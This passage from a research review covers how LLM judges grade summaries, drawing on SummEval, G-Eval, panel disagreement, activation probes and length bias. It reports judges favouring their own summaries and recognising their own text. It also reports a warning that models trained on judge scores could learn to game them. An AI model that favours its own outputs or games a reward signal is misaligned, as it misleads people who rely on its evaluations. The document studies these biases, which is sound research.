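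Labeling single sentences reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on sentences from TofuEval and another dataset, splitting each sentence into smaller claims. The mean claim score matched the human labels better than the minimum did for every judge on both datasets. A manual check also found unsupported claims in sentences that people had approved.

FaithBench is less exposed to this problem because its annotators marked specific pieces of text, and the worst of these determines a summary's label, so nobody had to weigh good sentences against bad ones. But annotators can still overlook a hallucination, and Tamber and colleagues found some wrong annotations in the collection. With FaithJudge, such an oversight affects the judge's examples as well as the final score, because an unmarked hallucination in one of the nine example summaries is shown to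 the judge as an acceptable statement.

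## SummEval and G-Eval: scoring news summaries on four dimensions

A faithful summary can still be badly organised, clumsy or full of trivia, so many researchers grade summaries on several qualities. A widely used collection is *SummEval*, which contains 1,600 news summaries, each rated by a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers. G-Eval, an LLM judge from 2023 whose scoring method researchers still use, matched human ratings of these summaries much better than older measures that count shared words. But a 2026 reanalysis found that a judge's scores can correlate well with the experts' ratings and hardly at all with the crowdworkers'.

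### Four dimensions and two panels

The summaries come from 16 systems published between 2017 and 2019. Each system summarised the same 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a bad summary that illustrates all four dimensions, along with its ratings. In the news article it summarizes, the football pundit Paul Merson mocks the Tottenham player Andros Townsend for coming on as a substitute with seven minutes left of a 0-0 draw.

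- **Coherence:** the summary jumps from a substitution to a goal, then to an insult and an England call-up. The experts gave it 2, 1 and 1.
- **Consistency:** it has Merson coming on as the substitute, and it reports a goal in the 89th minute of a goalless match. All three experts gave it 1.
- **Fluency:** one sentence has Townsend scoring "the tottenham midfielder", and another ends with "news news". The experts gave it 4, 2 and 3.
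- **Relevance:** it ends by inviting readers to click for the latest Arsenal news. The experts gave it 2, 1 and 2.

Both panels received the same instructions but differed in background and procedure. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had to be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia and to have completed at least 10,000 approved tasks. They earned about $12 an hour.

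The crowdworkers rated each summary once. The experts had a second round, in which they could see one another's scores and reconsidered ratings that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. In the first round, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowdworkers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49). After the second round, the experts' alpha was 0.71. Some of that rise probably comes from experts correcting mistakes and some from experts moving towards scores they had just seen, a risk that *SummEval* acknowledges. TREC's assessors faced a similar risk of being swayed when they could see a model's labels.

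The table shows how differently the experts and crowdworkers used the scale when they scored three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. Each cell gives the experts' average first and the crowdworkers' second.

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
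| Has the incident "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Ends a sentence with "camera camera camera" | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The experts penalised the false statement under consistency and the repetition under fluency, while the crowdworkers scored nearly everything between 3 and 4. Across the collection, the correlation between the two panels' average ratings was close to zero. SummEval therefore used only the experts' ratings to test automatic measures, and most later studies have done the same.

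### Counting shared words

Before LLM judges, researchers mostly scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person. Suppose the reference is "The library will close on 3 June". The false summary "The library will close on 3 July" contains six of the reference's seven words (86%), while the true summary "The library shuts in early June" contains only three (43%).

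ROUGE can still help rank systems, because its errors on single summaries partly average out. When *SummEval* ranked the systems by ROUGE-1, which counts single words, Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking was 0.53 for consistency and 0.52 for fluency, but only 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence. The conditions were favourable, because each article had 11 reference summaries, while many evaluations have only one.

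The reference summaries were also flawed. The dataset's compilers had made them by joining the bullet points that accompany CNN and Daily Mail articles, and some included links to other stories. The experts rated the first three sentences of an article above its reference summary on all four dimensions, by 0.9 points on coherence and 0.5 on consistency. A system trained on such references could learn to reproduce their faults, which may be why the Merson summary includes an invitation to read Arsenal news.

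### How G-Eval computes a score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, described a judge that needs no reference summary. It grades one dimension at a time, in four steps:

1. A developer writes a short introduction to the task and a criterion. For coherence, the criterion repeats SummEval's definition.
2. The language model expands these into a list of evaluation steps, which the developer reuses for every summary.
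3. The model receives the introduction, criterion, steps, article and summary, followed by a form with a blank after "Coherence:".
4. A program works out how probable each rating from 1 to 5 is as the model's entry in the form, and combines the five into a single score.

The final score is the sum of each rating times its probability:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

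If the model gives a hypothetical summary a 1 with probability 0.05, a 2 with probability 0.40, a 3 with probability 0.45 and a 4 with probability 0.10, the summary's score is 0.05 + 0.80 + 1.35 + 0.40 = 2.60. Another summary, with probabilities of 0.15 for a 2, 0.55 for a 3 and 0.30 for a 4, scores 0.30 + 1.65 + 1.20 = 3.15. A judge that returned only its most probable rating, as EvalAssist does, would give both summaries a 3. This method suits yes-or-no verdicts but discards information when the options form a scale.

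Liu and colleagues introduced the weighting because models tended to overuse one rating, often 3, and to answer in whole numbers even when asked for decimals. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they ran each prompt 20 times and estimated the probabilities from how often each rating appeared. If 9 of the 20 answers were 3, for example, that rating would get a probability of 0.45.

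The generated steps can mix one dimension with another. In the paper's example, the steps for coherence include checking whether the summary covers the article's main points. That is a test of relevance, so a well-organised summary that leaves out an important fact could lose marks for coherence.

### G-Eval's results and the early doubts

The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of single summaries. UniEval, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, is a smaller language model trained specifically to evaluate text.

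| Dimension | ROUGE-1 | UniEval | G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | G-Eval with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.167 | 0.575 | 0.440 | 0.582 |
| Consistency | 0.160 | 0.446 | 0.386 | 0.507 |
| Fluency | 0.115 | 0.449 | 0.424 | 0.506 |
| Relevance | 0.326 | 0.426 | 0.385 | 0.547 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 scored far higher than ROUGE on every dimension. It had a clear lead over UniEval on relevance but a negligible one on coherence. G-Eval with GPT-3.5 scored lower than UniEval on all four dimensions. The paper's headline average for GPT-4 is 0.514, although its four published figures average 0.536.

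G-Eval's agreement with human ratings is mostly due to GPT-4 and a clear description of the task. Removing either the generated steps or the probability weighting lowered the correlations by only 0.016 on average. Asking only for a score from 1 to 5, with no criterion or steps, lowered them by about 0.07.

Liu and colleagues found that their judge gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher scores than human-written ones, even where people preferred the human version. Later studies of human and model text examine this bias more closely. They also warned that if developers used such scores as a reward in training, models could learn to write summaries that score well with the judge but serve readers less well. Because companies keep updating their models, they added, the same prompt may give different scores a few months later. According to a survey by Haldar and colleagues, other researchers soon found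 that judges reward style over substance and sometimes give the same text different scores on different runs.

Another weakness, which received less attention, is that the G-Eval paper reports correlations "with human" ratings without specifying which of SummEval's two panels it used. The ratings are almost certainly the experts', because no judge's correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings comes near 0.5.

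### One judge, two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared the same judges with each panel separately. The judges were six Qwen2.5-Instruct models, from an open-weight family released in 2024, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each scored all 1,600 summaries using G-Eval-style criteria and probability-weighted ratings. Narayanan then calculated Pearson correlations between each judge's scores and each panel's average ratings.

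The largest judge gave these results:

| Dimension | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same judge, with the same scores, looks fairly good in the first column and useless in the second. A weak judge can't explain this difference, because the experts' average ratings predict the crowd's ratings no better than the judge's scores do.

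Larger judges generally agreed more with the experts, but not with the crowd. Averaged over the four dimensions, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, with a dip at 3 billion parameters that Narayanan attributes to sensitivity to the prompt. The correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

Even the largest judge did not fully match an expert. One expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other two at 0.72 for coherence, 0.93 for consistency and 0.79 for fluency. The judge did as well only on relevance, with 0.594 against the expert's 0.595. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because they had seen one another's scores before giving their final ratings.

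### Consistent ratings of the wrong thing

The crowdworkers agreed with each other too closely for random or careless clicking to explain their ratings. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. By a standard calculation, the reliability of the crowd's average rating, meaning the share of its variation that isn't noise, was about 0.83 on every dimension. For the experts, it ranged from 0.71 on relevance to 0.96 on consistency.

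Reliability is the extent to which similar people would give the texts the same ratings again. Validity is the extent to which the ratings measure what they are supposed to. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, as an invented case with two articles and two systems shows. Suppose every expert gives the ratings in the third column and every crowdworker gives those in the fourth.

| Article | System | Each expert | Each crowdworker |
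|---|---|---|---|
| Football | A | 5 | 4 |
| Football | B | 3 | 4 |
| Politics | A | 5 | 3 |
| Politics | B | 3 | 3 |

Both panels are perfectly reliable, since the members of each panel never disagree with one another. But the experts' ratings depend only on which system wrote the summary, the crowdworkers' ratings depend only on the article, and the correlation between the two is zero. The crowdworkers' ratings therefore can't show whether A or B writes better summaries, however many crowdworkers take part.

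SummEval's real ratings show a similar pattern. Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in each panel's ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the dimension, and about 1% for the crowd, which is what chance would produce with 16 systems. The news article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

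The usual correction for noisy human ratings divides a judge's correlation by the highest value the noise would allow, but this doesn't reveal the problem. For coherence, that limit is 0.89 with the experts and 0.91 with the crowd, so the corrected correlations are 0.57 ÷ 0.89 = 0.64 and 0.03 ÷ 0.91 = 0.03. The crowd's higher limit makes its ratings look like a slightly better target than the experts', so the judge appears to be at fault for the low correlation with the crowd.

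Narayanan therefore recommends checking whether human ratings distinguish between the things a benchmark is meant to compare, which here are summarization systems. Ratings that fail this check can't validate a judge that ranks systems. Passing it proves little, however, because summary length also passes. The system that wrote a summary accounts for 34% of the variation in length, the same share as for the experts' consistency ratings.

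### Why the panels differ

The cause of the gap between the crowdworkers' and experts' ratings remains unknown. The SummEval team suspected a halo effect, in which a crowdworker's overall impression of a summary influences all four ratings. Narayanan found a mild halo, but it can't account for the gap. If the crowdworkers had simply rated overall quality four times, their ratings should have followed the experts' overall opinion, but the correlation between the two panels' overall scores was only 0.07. Length also explains little of the gap, since its correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings never exceeded 0.09.

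The article also explains only part of the crowdworkers' agreement. If more than 80% of the variation in their average ratings reflects something they agreed on, and the article accounts for at most 16%, then most of what they agreed on differs between summaries of the same article. It is hard to think of a quality of a summary that would vary in this way and yet be almost unrelated to the system that wrote it, its length and the experts' ratings.

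A clerical error could explain this pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and their ratings would still differ between articles, but the ratings would lose nearly every link to the summarization system, summary length and expert ratings. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing the published figures for agreement within each panel, but this error would not change those figures. There is no direct evidence that it occurred, but a new group of crowdworkers could rate a few hundred of the same summaries to find out.

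Narayanan considers only explanations based on how the SummEval team commissioned the ratings, such as the experts' second round, and warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The study doesn't establish that the experts are right either. They are summarization researchers, and ordinary newspaper readers might want something else from a summary.

The study is also limited to one dataset, one model family and one prompt for each dimension, and the judge's scores are partly related to the length of the summary. A search of 13 collections for testing judges found no other that allows the same comparison for single texts, because most merge their graders' ratings or have only one panel. There is a precedent in machine translation, where an earlier study found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and that some automatic measures matched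 the professionals' rankings more closely.

Whatever the cause, anyone who reports a judge's agreement with people should specify which people and publish each panel's ratings separately.

### Which summaries are hard to grade

An average correlation can also hide disagreement about which summaries are difficult to grade. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by having 17 open-weight judges, with 0.8 billion to 14 billion parameters, rate every SummEval summary on all four dimensions.

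They used a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. Here it separates the quality of a summary from the habits of whoever rates it:

log-odds of the next higher rating = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − strictness on that dimension − difficulty of that step on the scale

Cong and colleagues fitted the model once to the human ratings and once to the judges' ratings. They used each fit to predict every rater's ratings, then measured how far the actual ratings were from the predictions. Suppose the model predicts that three raters will give a summary 3.8, 3.2 and 4.1 for coherence, and they give 4, 2 and 5. The gaps are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.9, which average 0.77. Cong and colleagues call this average "residual hardness", and a high value suggests that a summary is hard to grade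 on that dimension.

| Panels compared | Correlation on quality | Correlation on hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All human raters and all 17 judges | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All human raters and the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Experts only and the same seven judges | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The judges agreed moderately with people about which summaries were good, but barely agreed with them about which were hard to grade. The table also supports Narayanan's finding. Removing the crowdworkers raised the correlation on quality from 0.41 to 0.69, while removing the smallest judges raised it by only 0.04.

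The mismatch between the judges and people was greatest for consistency and coherence. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if it was above the median for its group. By this measure, consistency was hard for the judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for the judges in 35% and for people in 57%. Fluency and relevance showed almost no difference. The mismatch may arise because judging consistency requires checking each claim against the article, which small models do unevenly, whereas people differ more in what they expect of a well-organised text.

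"Hardness" here means unexpected disagreement within a group, not difficulty. If all 17 judges overlooked the same false statement, their ratings would match and the case would count as easy. The measure is also noisy, especially with only three experts, and noise alone would keep the correlations on hardness low. The study is therefore better evidence of a difference between dimensions than of a complete mismatch on individual cases.

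Cong and colleagues suggest using human graders for summaries that are easy for people to score but hard for models. They trained a simple program to identify these summaries from features such as length, vocabulary and the number of digits. Given one such summary and one other, the program ranked the correct one higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse on articles it had not seen in training, so it is not yet a practical way to divide the work between people and models.

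### What a judge's activations contain

Haldar and colleagues examined what happens inside a judge before it gives a rating. They used two open-weight models as judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B, and rounded G-Eval's probability-weighted score to a whole number. Immediately before each rating, they recorded the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that carry its intermediate results from one layer to the next.

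A sparse autoencoder re-expressed these activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one summary. Haldar and colleagues kept the few dozen features that were active more often for summaries the experts had rated highly, or more often for those they had rated poorly. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' ratings from these features, and tested it on the other 320. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha with the experts' median rating.

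| Dimension | Gemma 3: stated score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: stated score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe matched the experts better than the stated score did in seven of the eight comparisons, all except Gemma 3 on consistency. Both differences on relevance were within the margin of error. The gap was by far the widest on fluency, where the stated scores agreed with the experts less than expected by chance.

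Much of the fluency gap comes from how the judges used the scale. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts' rating for only 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 for 25%. When the models differed from the experts, they usually scored lower. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the judges to penalise capitalization errors and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. The experts had the same definition of fluency but evidently ignored the missing capitals.

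The judges still ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did. Kendall's tau between their unrounded fluency scores and the experts' ratings was 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5. Uniformly low scores reduce alpha but not a correlation, so G-Eval could have a positive correlation on fluency while judges using much the same method have a negative alpha.

The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on more than a thousand expert ratings while the judge had none. To make it fairer, Haldar and colleagues trained a second probe on the same ratings but gave it only the judge's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5. Its alpha on fluency was 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5. Learning how the experts use the scale therefore closes roughly three-quarters of the gap. The remaining difference of about 0.2 is better evidence that the activations contain information about fluency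 that is missing from the stated score.

Some doubts remain about what the probes detect. The training and test sets included summaries by the same systems, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising a system's style and predicting its usual rating. Haldar and colleagues found that 13 surface features, such as length and punctuation, predicted the ratings poorly, which makes this explanation less likely. Testing the probes on systems absent from training would be a stronger check. The published descriptions of Gemma 3's selected features mention numbers and code, which have no apparent connection to good writing. The study also does not show that a judge uses these features when it chooses a rating.

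Haldar and colleagues offer the probes as a way to diagnose a judge, not to replace its scores. A developer whose judge's scores differ from human ratings could use a probe to check whether the judge failed to detect a fault or detected it but gave an unsuitable score. In the second case, a clearer rubric or a correction to the scale may be enough. The method works only with open-weight models, because it needs access to the activations.

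### Small judges and old summaries

None of the three 2026 studies tested a leading model of its year. Narayanan's largest judge has 32 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Its average Pearson correlation with the experts, 0.55, is close to the average Spearman correlation that GPT-4 reached in 2023. Cong and colleagues included some newer models, but none with more than 14 billion parameters.

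The findings about the crowd should hold for stronger judges because they concern the human ratings. If those ratings don't distinguish between the systems, researchers can't use them to show that a better model ranks the systems well. The findings about consistency and fluency depend much more on the judge. A leading model might check claims more evenly than a 7-billion-parameter one, or treat missing capitals as irrelevant, but researchers would have to rerun the tests to find out.

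SummEval's summaries are also outdated. Most of its systems copied heavily from the articles and averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, while two poor ones averaged 3.3 and 3.4. A judge can get a respectable correlation by spotting those two systems' garbled output. Current models rarely write garbled text like "camera camera camera", and their mistakes are more like the plausible inventions in FaithBench, which LLM judges often miss. SummEval's ratings have also been public since 2020, so newer judges may have seen them in training. A high score on SummEval is therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade the summaries that models write today.

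## Human-written against model-written summaries

The 2023 judge G-Eval favoured model-written summaries over human ones, and in experiments in 2024, judges preferred their own summaries in particular. But in a much larger study from June 2026, five leading models and human graders usually ranked human summaries above model-written ones.

An LLM judge may prefer a model's summary because the summary is better or because the judge is biased. To tell which, researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, or a comparison of summaries that differ in author but not in quality.

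### Self-preference and self-recognition in 2024

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 2,000 news articles, half from CNN and the Daily Mail and half from XSUM, a collection with one-sentence summaries. Each model saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. It had to choose the better summary in one prompt (self-preference) and the one it had written in another (self-recognition). The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means no preference.

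All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at picking out its own summary from a pair. It did much worse when shown one summary at a time, giving an average probability of 4% to having written its own summaries and 20% to having written Llama 2's.

When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each compared their own summaries with the other's, their scores for their own summaries added up to more than 1, which is a sign of bias that can be detected without human ratings. If the scores were 0.7 and 0.6, for example, there would be some articles on which each model favored its own summary, and one of them would have to be wrong.

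In the final version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues also report hiring 20 people to compare the models' summaries. The participants preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, much smaller leads than GPT-4 gave its own summaries.

But these people never compared a model's summary with a human one, the comparison in which the models' preference was strongest. The human summaries were also weak. One from CNN begins "Harry Potter star Daniel Radcliffe gets £20M fortune as he turns 18 Monday" and continues as a list of clipped highlights. SummEval's experts rated references of this kind below the first three sentences of the article, so a judge that preferred GPT-4's version may well have been right.

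### Does recognition cause preference?

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. They further trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were over 90% accurate, and self-preference rose in line with self-recognition. The same happened when the models were trained on one news collection and tested on the other.

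The paper offers three arguments that recognition is the cause:

- Fine-tuning had not simply led the models to write better summaries. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.
- False labels could reverse a preference. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary carried a label naming them as its author. But the labels had no clear effect on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, or on Llama 2.
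- Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line between recognition and preference.

The third argument is open to another reading, because if training on vowels moves both scores together, something other than recognition may drive them. This could be confidence, since fine-tuning on self-recognition also made the models' pairwise answers more extreme. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support the causal claim but don't fully establish it.

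### Self-preference or ordinary error

A judge may also pick its own inferior text because it cannot tell which text is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate this error from self-preference. They measure the probability that a judge picks its own text when that text is the worse of two, then substitute another model's losing text and measure again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

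In a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B gave its own losing answers a probability of 43.5%, 22.9 points more than it gave other models' losing answers. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own losing answers a probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models'. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

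Those averages combine news summaries with mathematics, code and other tasks. For the summaries, GPT-5 judged which text was better, after a small check against human opinion. The method also compares one model's text with another's, so any preference judges have for model-written prose in general would cancel out.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, looked for such a general preference. They had nine small judges, most with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, choose between human and model summaries. The judges rarely chose the human summary. They favoured the model's summary most when it shared few words with the human version, and did so even when the tiny Gemma 3 1B had written it. However, no human graders compared the summaries, so some of these choices may have been correct.

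### Six summaries of each document

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five kinds of material: Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. Three people graded the summaries of each of 1,820 documents, and the same five models judged the summaries of 11,499.

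Human and LLM judges followed nearly the same procedure. They saw the source and all six summaries in random order with no names attached. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, then ranked all six overall.

- **Informativeness:** the summary contains the key points.
- **Faithfulness:** its claims are accurate. Graders could use outside references to check general knowledge, so this is looser than the usual definition.
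- **Coherence:** it is well organised, grammatical and easy to read, which covers much of what SummEval calls fluency.
- **Conciseness:** it has no repetition or padding.

To limit bias, Liu and colleagues shuffled the summaries separately for each document and judge, told the judges to ignore position and familiar style, and excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries. Shuffling keeps position bias from systematically favoring any one source, though the bias can still distort individual verdicts.

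Human graders ranked the human-written summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time, and the LLM judges did so 70% to 95% of the time. On individual qualities, the judges' rankings agreed fairly well with the human graders' (Kendall's tau of 0.61 to 0.78).

### Ahead on content, roughly level on form

The table shows how much higher the judges scored human summaries than each model's summaries. The first figure excludes the model's scores for its own summaries, and the second includes them. A negative figure means the model's summaries scored higher.

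| Quality | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.47 / 0.37 |
| Faithfulness | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.32 |
| Coherence | 0.02 / −0.13 | −0.12 / −0.16 | 0.06 / −0.02 | 0.15 / 0.09 | −0.03 / −0.10 |
| Conciseness | 0.09 / −0.01 | −0.04 / −0.09 | −0.18 / −0.24 | 0.17 / 0.06 | 0.10 / 0.05 |

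When self-judgements are excluded, the model judges score human summaries higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, and all ten differences are statistically significant. On coherence and conciseness, only four of the ten differences are significant. Two favour the human summaries over Qwen's, one favours Claude's on coherence, and one favours Gemini's on conciseness. Human graders showed a similar pattern. They scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but scored GPT's and Claude's 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

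Claude's summaries score higher than the human-written ones on coherence, Gemini's score higher on conciseness, and GPT's come closest to the human score on content. Averaging the four qualities hides these differences, because the human summaries then lead GPT's by 0.17 points and both Claude's and Gemini's by 0.18.

Liu and colleagues suggest that model summaries did better in earlier studies because a single overall preference mixes fluency with content. But their own graders also ranked the summaries overall, and they strongly preferred the human ones. Scoring content first may have led the graders to give it more weight in the ranking. Having a second group rank the summaries without scoring them first would have tested this.

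### What the models' verdicts on themselves add

When Liu and colleagues included each model's verdicts on its own summaries, the lead of human-written summaries shrank for every model on every quality. It remained positive on informativeness and faithfulness but turned negative for GPT on coherence and conciseness and for Gemini on coherence.

The table can also be used to estimate how much each judge favoured its own summaries. A model's own verdict makes up a fifth of its five-judge average, and including it cut the human lead over Claude on faithfulness by 0.23 points. Claude must therefore have scored its own summaries about 1.15 points higher than the other four judges did (5 × 0.23). Averaged over the five models, this gap was about 0.7 points on faithfulness and 0.3 to 0.4 on the other qualities. A judge that is generous to everyone would also show a gap, but differences in generosity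 cancel out when averaged over all five judges, so some self-preference is likely.

Liu and colleagues associate self-preference with form because only the lead on form changed sign. But that lead changed sign because it was already close to zero, and the largest shift was on faithfulness. They also asked the five models to summarise the paper itself, and marked as an error Gemini's statement that self-judgements mainly inflate scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The published figures support Gemini's statement about faithfulness, but not about informativeness.

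Other recent studies found less uniform results. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b.

### Who wrote the human summaries

The "human" summaries came from very different kinds of writers, and some are partly the work of models.

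For the novels in *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) had commercial models draft a synopsis of each chapter. Annotators then chose the main events, corrected conflicts and rewrote the result in their own words. The dataset for the news groups, from *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023), has no written summaries. Its references are questions and answers that GPT-3.5 produced and people checked. Liu and colleagues do not explain what they used as the human summary for these groups.

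In other studies, specialists wrote the summaries. According to *SciNews* (2024), researchers or their institutions supplied the news articles about papers, and editors revised them. In *What Is That Talk About?* (2025), the summaries of conference talks are abstracts that researchers wrote for their own papers. These writers know more than the source contains, which helps them choose the important points but also leads them to add background.

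One result depends on whether those additions count as errors. Liu and colleagues also ran four automatic fact-checking methods. When the methods could use only the source document, human summaries of research papers scored 0.689, lower than all five models (0.724 to 0.752). When the methods could also search the web, the human score rose to about the level of the other datasets. On the other four datasets, human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than model summaries even when the methods could use only the source.

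The models might also have seen the published summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues paid 81 crowdworkers to write 120 new ones without AI tools. With these summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, for example from 0.34 to 0.43 points for informativeness on research papers. This is good evidence that the lead does not depend on specialist authors. The increase is also surprising, because the workers had at most two hours per document and the longest novel extracts are about 128,000 tokens.

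### Who graded them

Only 167 of the 787 candidate human graders passed a test that required their scores to correlate at 0.65 or more with those of a subject expert on every quality. Liu and colleagues later removed graders whose scores drifted from the others'. The remaining graders agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.84, partly because they had been selected this way. The selection avoids the gap between crowdworkers and experts found in SummEval, but the results may reflect the experts' taste more than that of ordinary readers.

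Ordinary readers may prefer summaries that a model wrote or edited. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people preferred model summaries to those of freelance writers up to 84% of the time. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a model had edited, while human-written and fully model-generated abstracts each got 27% to 28%. By contrast, in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the human summary came first in 52% of rankings against three models' summaries.

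The length of the source probably explains some of the difference. Liu and colleagues divided the research papers into three groups by length. In the shortest group, the judges rated human-written summaries 0.18 points higher than model-written ones on informativeness and slightly lower on coherence. In the longest group, they rated the human-written summaries higher on both, by 0.54 points on informativeness and 0.13 on coherence. News stories are usually much shorter than research papers, so human writers have less chance to outdo models by choosing what matters.

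### Length preference

Judges may also prefer a summary simply because it is longer. When Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare model summaries, the longer one won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge made a consistent choice. They then had a program count the words and send each summary back for revision until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. After that, the longer summary won only 57%.

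The drop shows that length and preference are closely linked, but not how much of the link is bias, since a longer summary has room for more facts. Asking a model for a certain length is not enough to control for length, because the models' first drafts came within 10% of the target only 7% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Fang and colleagues asked their models for about 100 words to match the human summaries, so length may still have affected their results.

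LLM judges can also prefer shorter summaries. Huang and colleagues found that when GPT-4 scored summaries one at a time for how much of the important information they covered, it favoured the shorter version in 53% of cases and an extended version in 16%. This preference almost disappeared when GPT-4 compared the summaries in pairs.

A preference for longer texts probably does not explain the June 2026 result. The human summaries were shorter than the models' on all five datasets, so judges with that preference would have ranked the human summaries lower.

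## Summaries graded by specialists in medicine, law and editing

It may take a physician or a lawyer to notice what is wrong with a summary of a patient's record or a legal argument. Three studies from 2025 compared language-model judges with specialists. In the clinical study, the best judge agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would. In the legal study, an expert considered the model's ratings fairer than those of human graders, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the editorial study, the models hardly agreed with the expert at all. Research from 2026 found that language-model judges often overlook information missing from clinical summaries.

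### Nine qualities of a clinical summary

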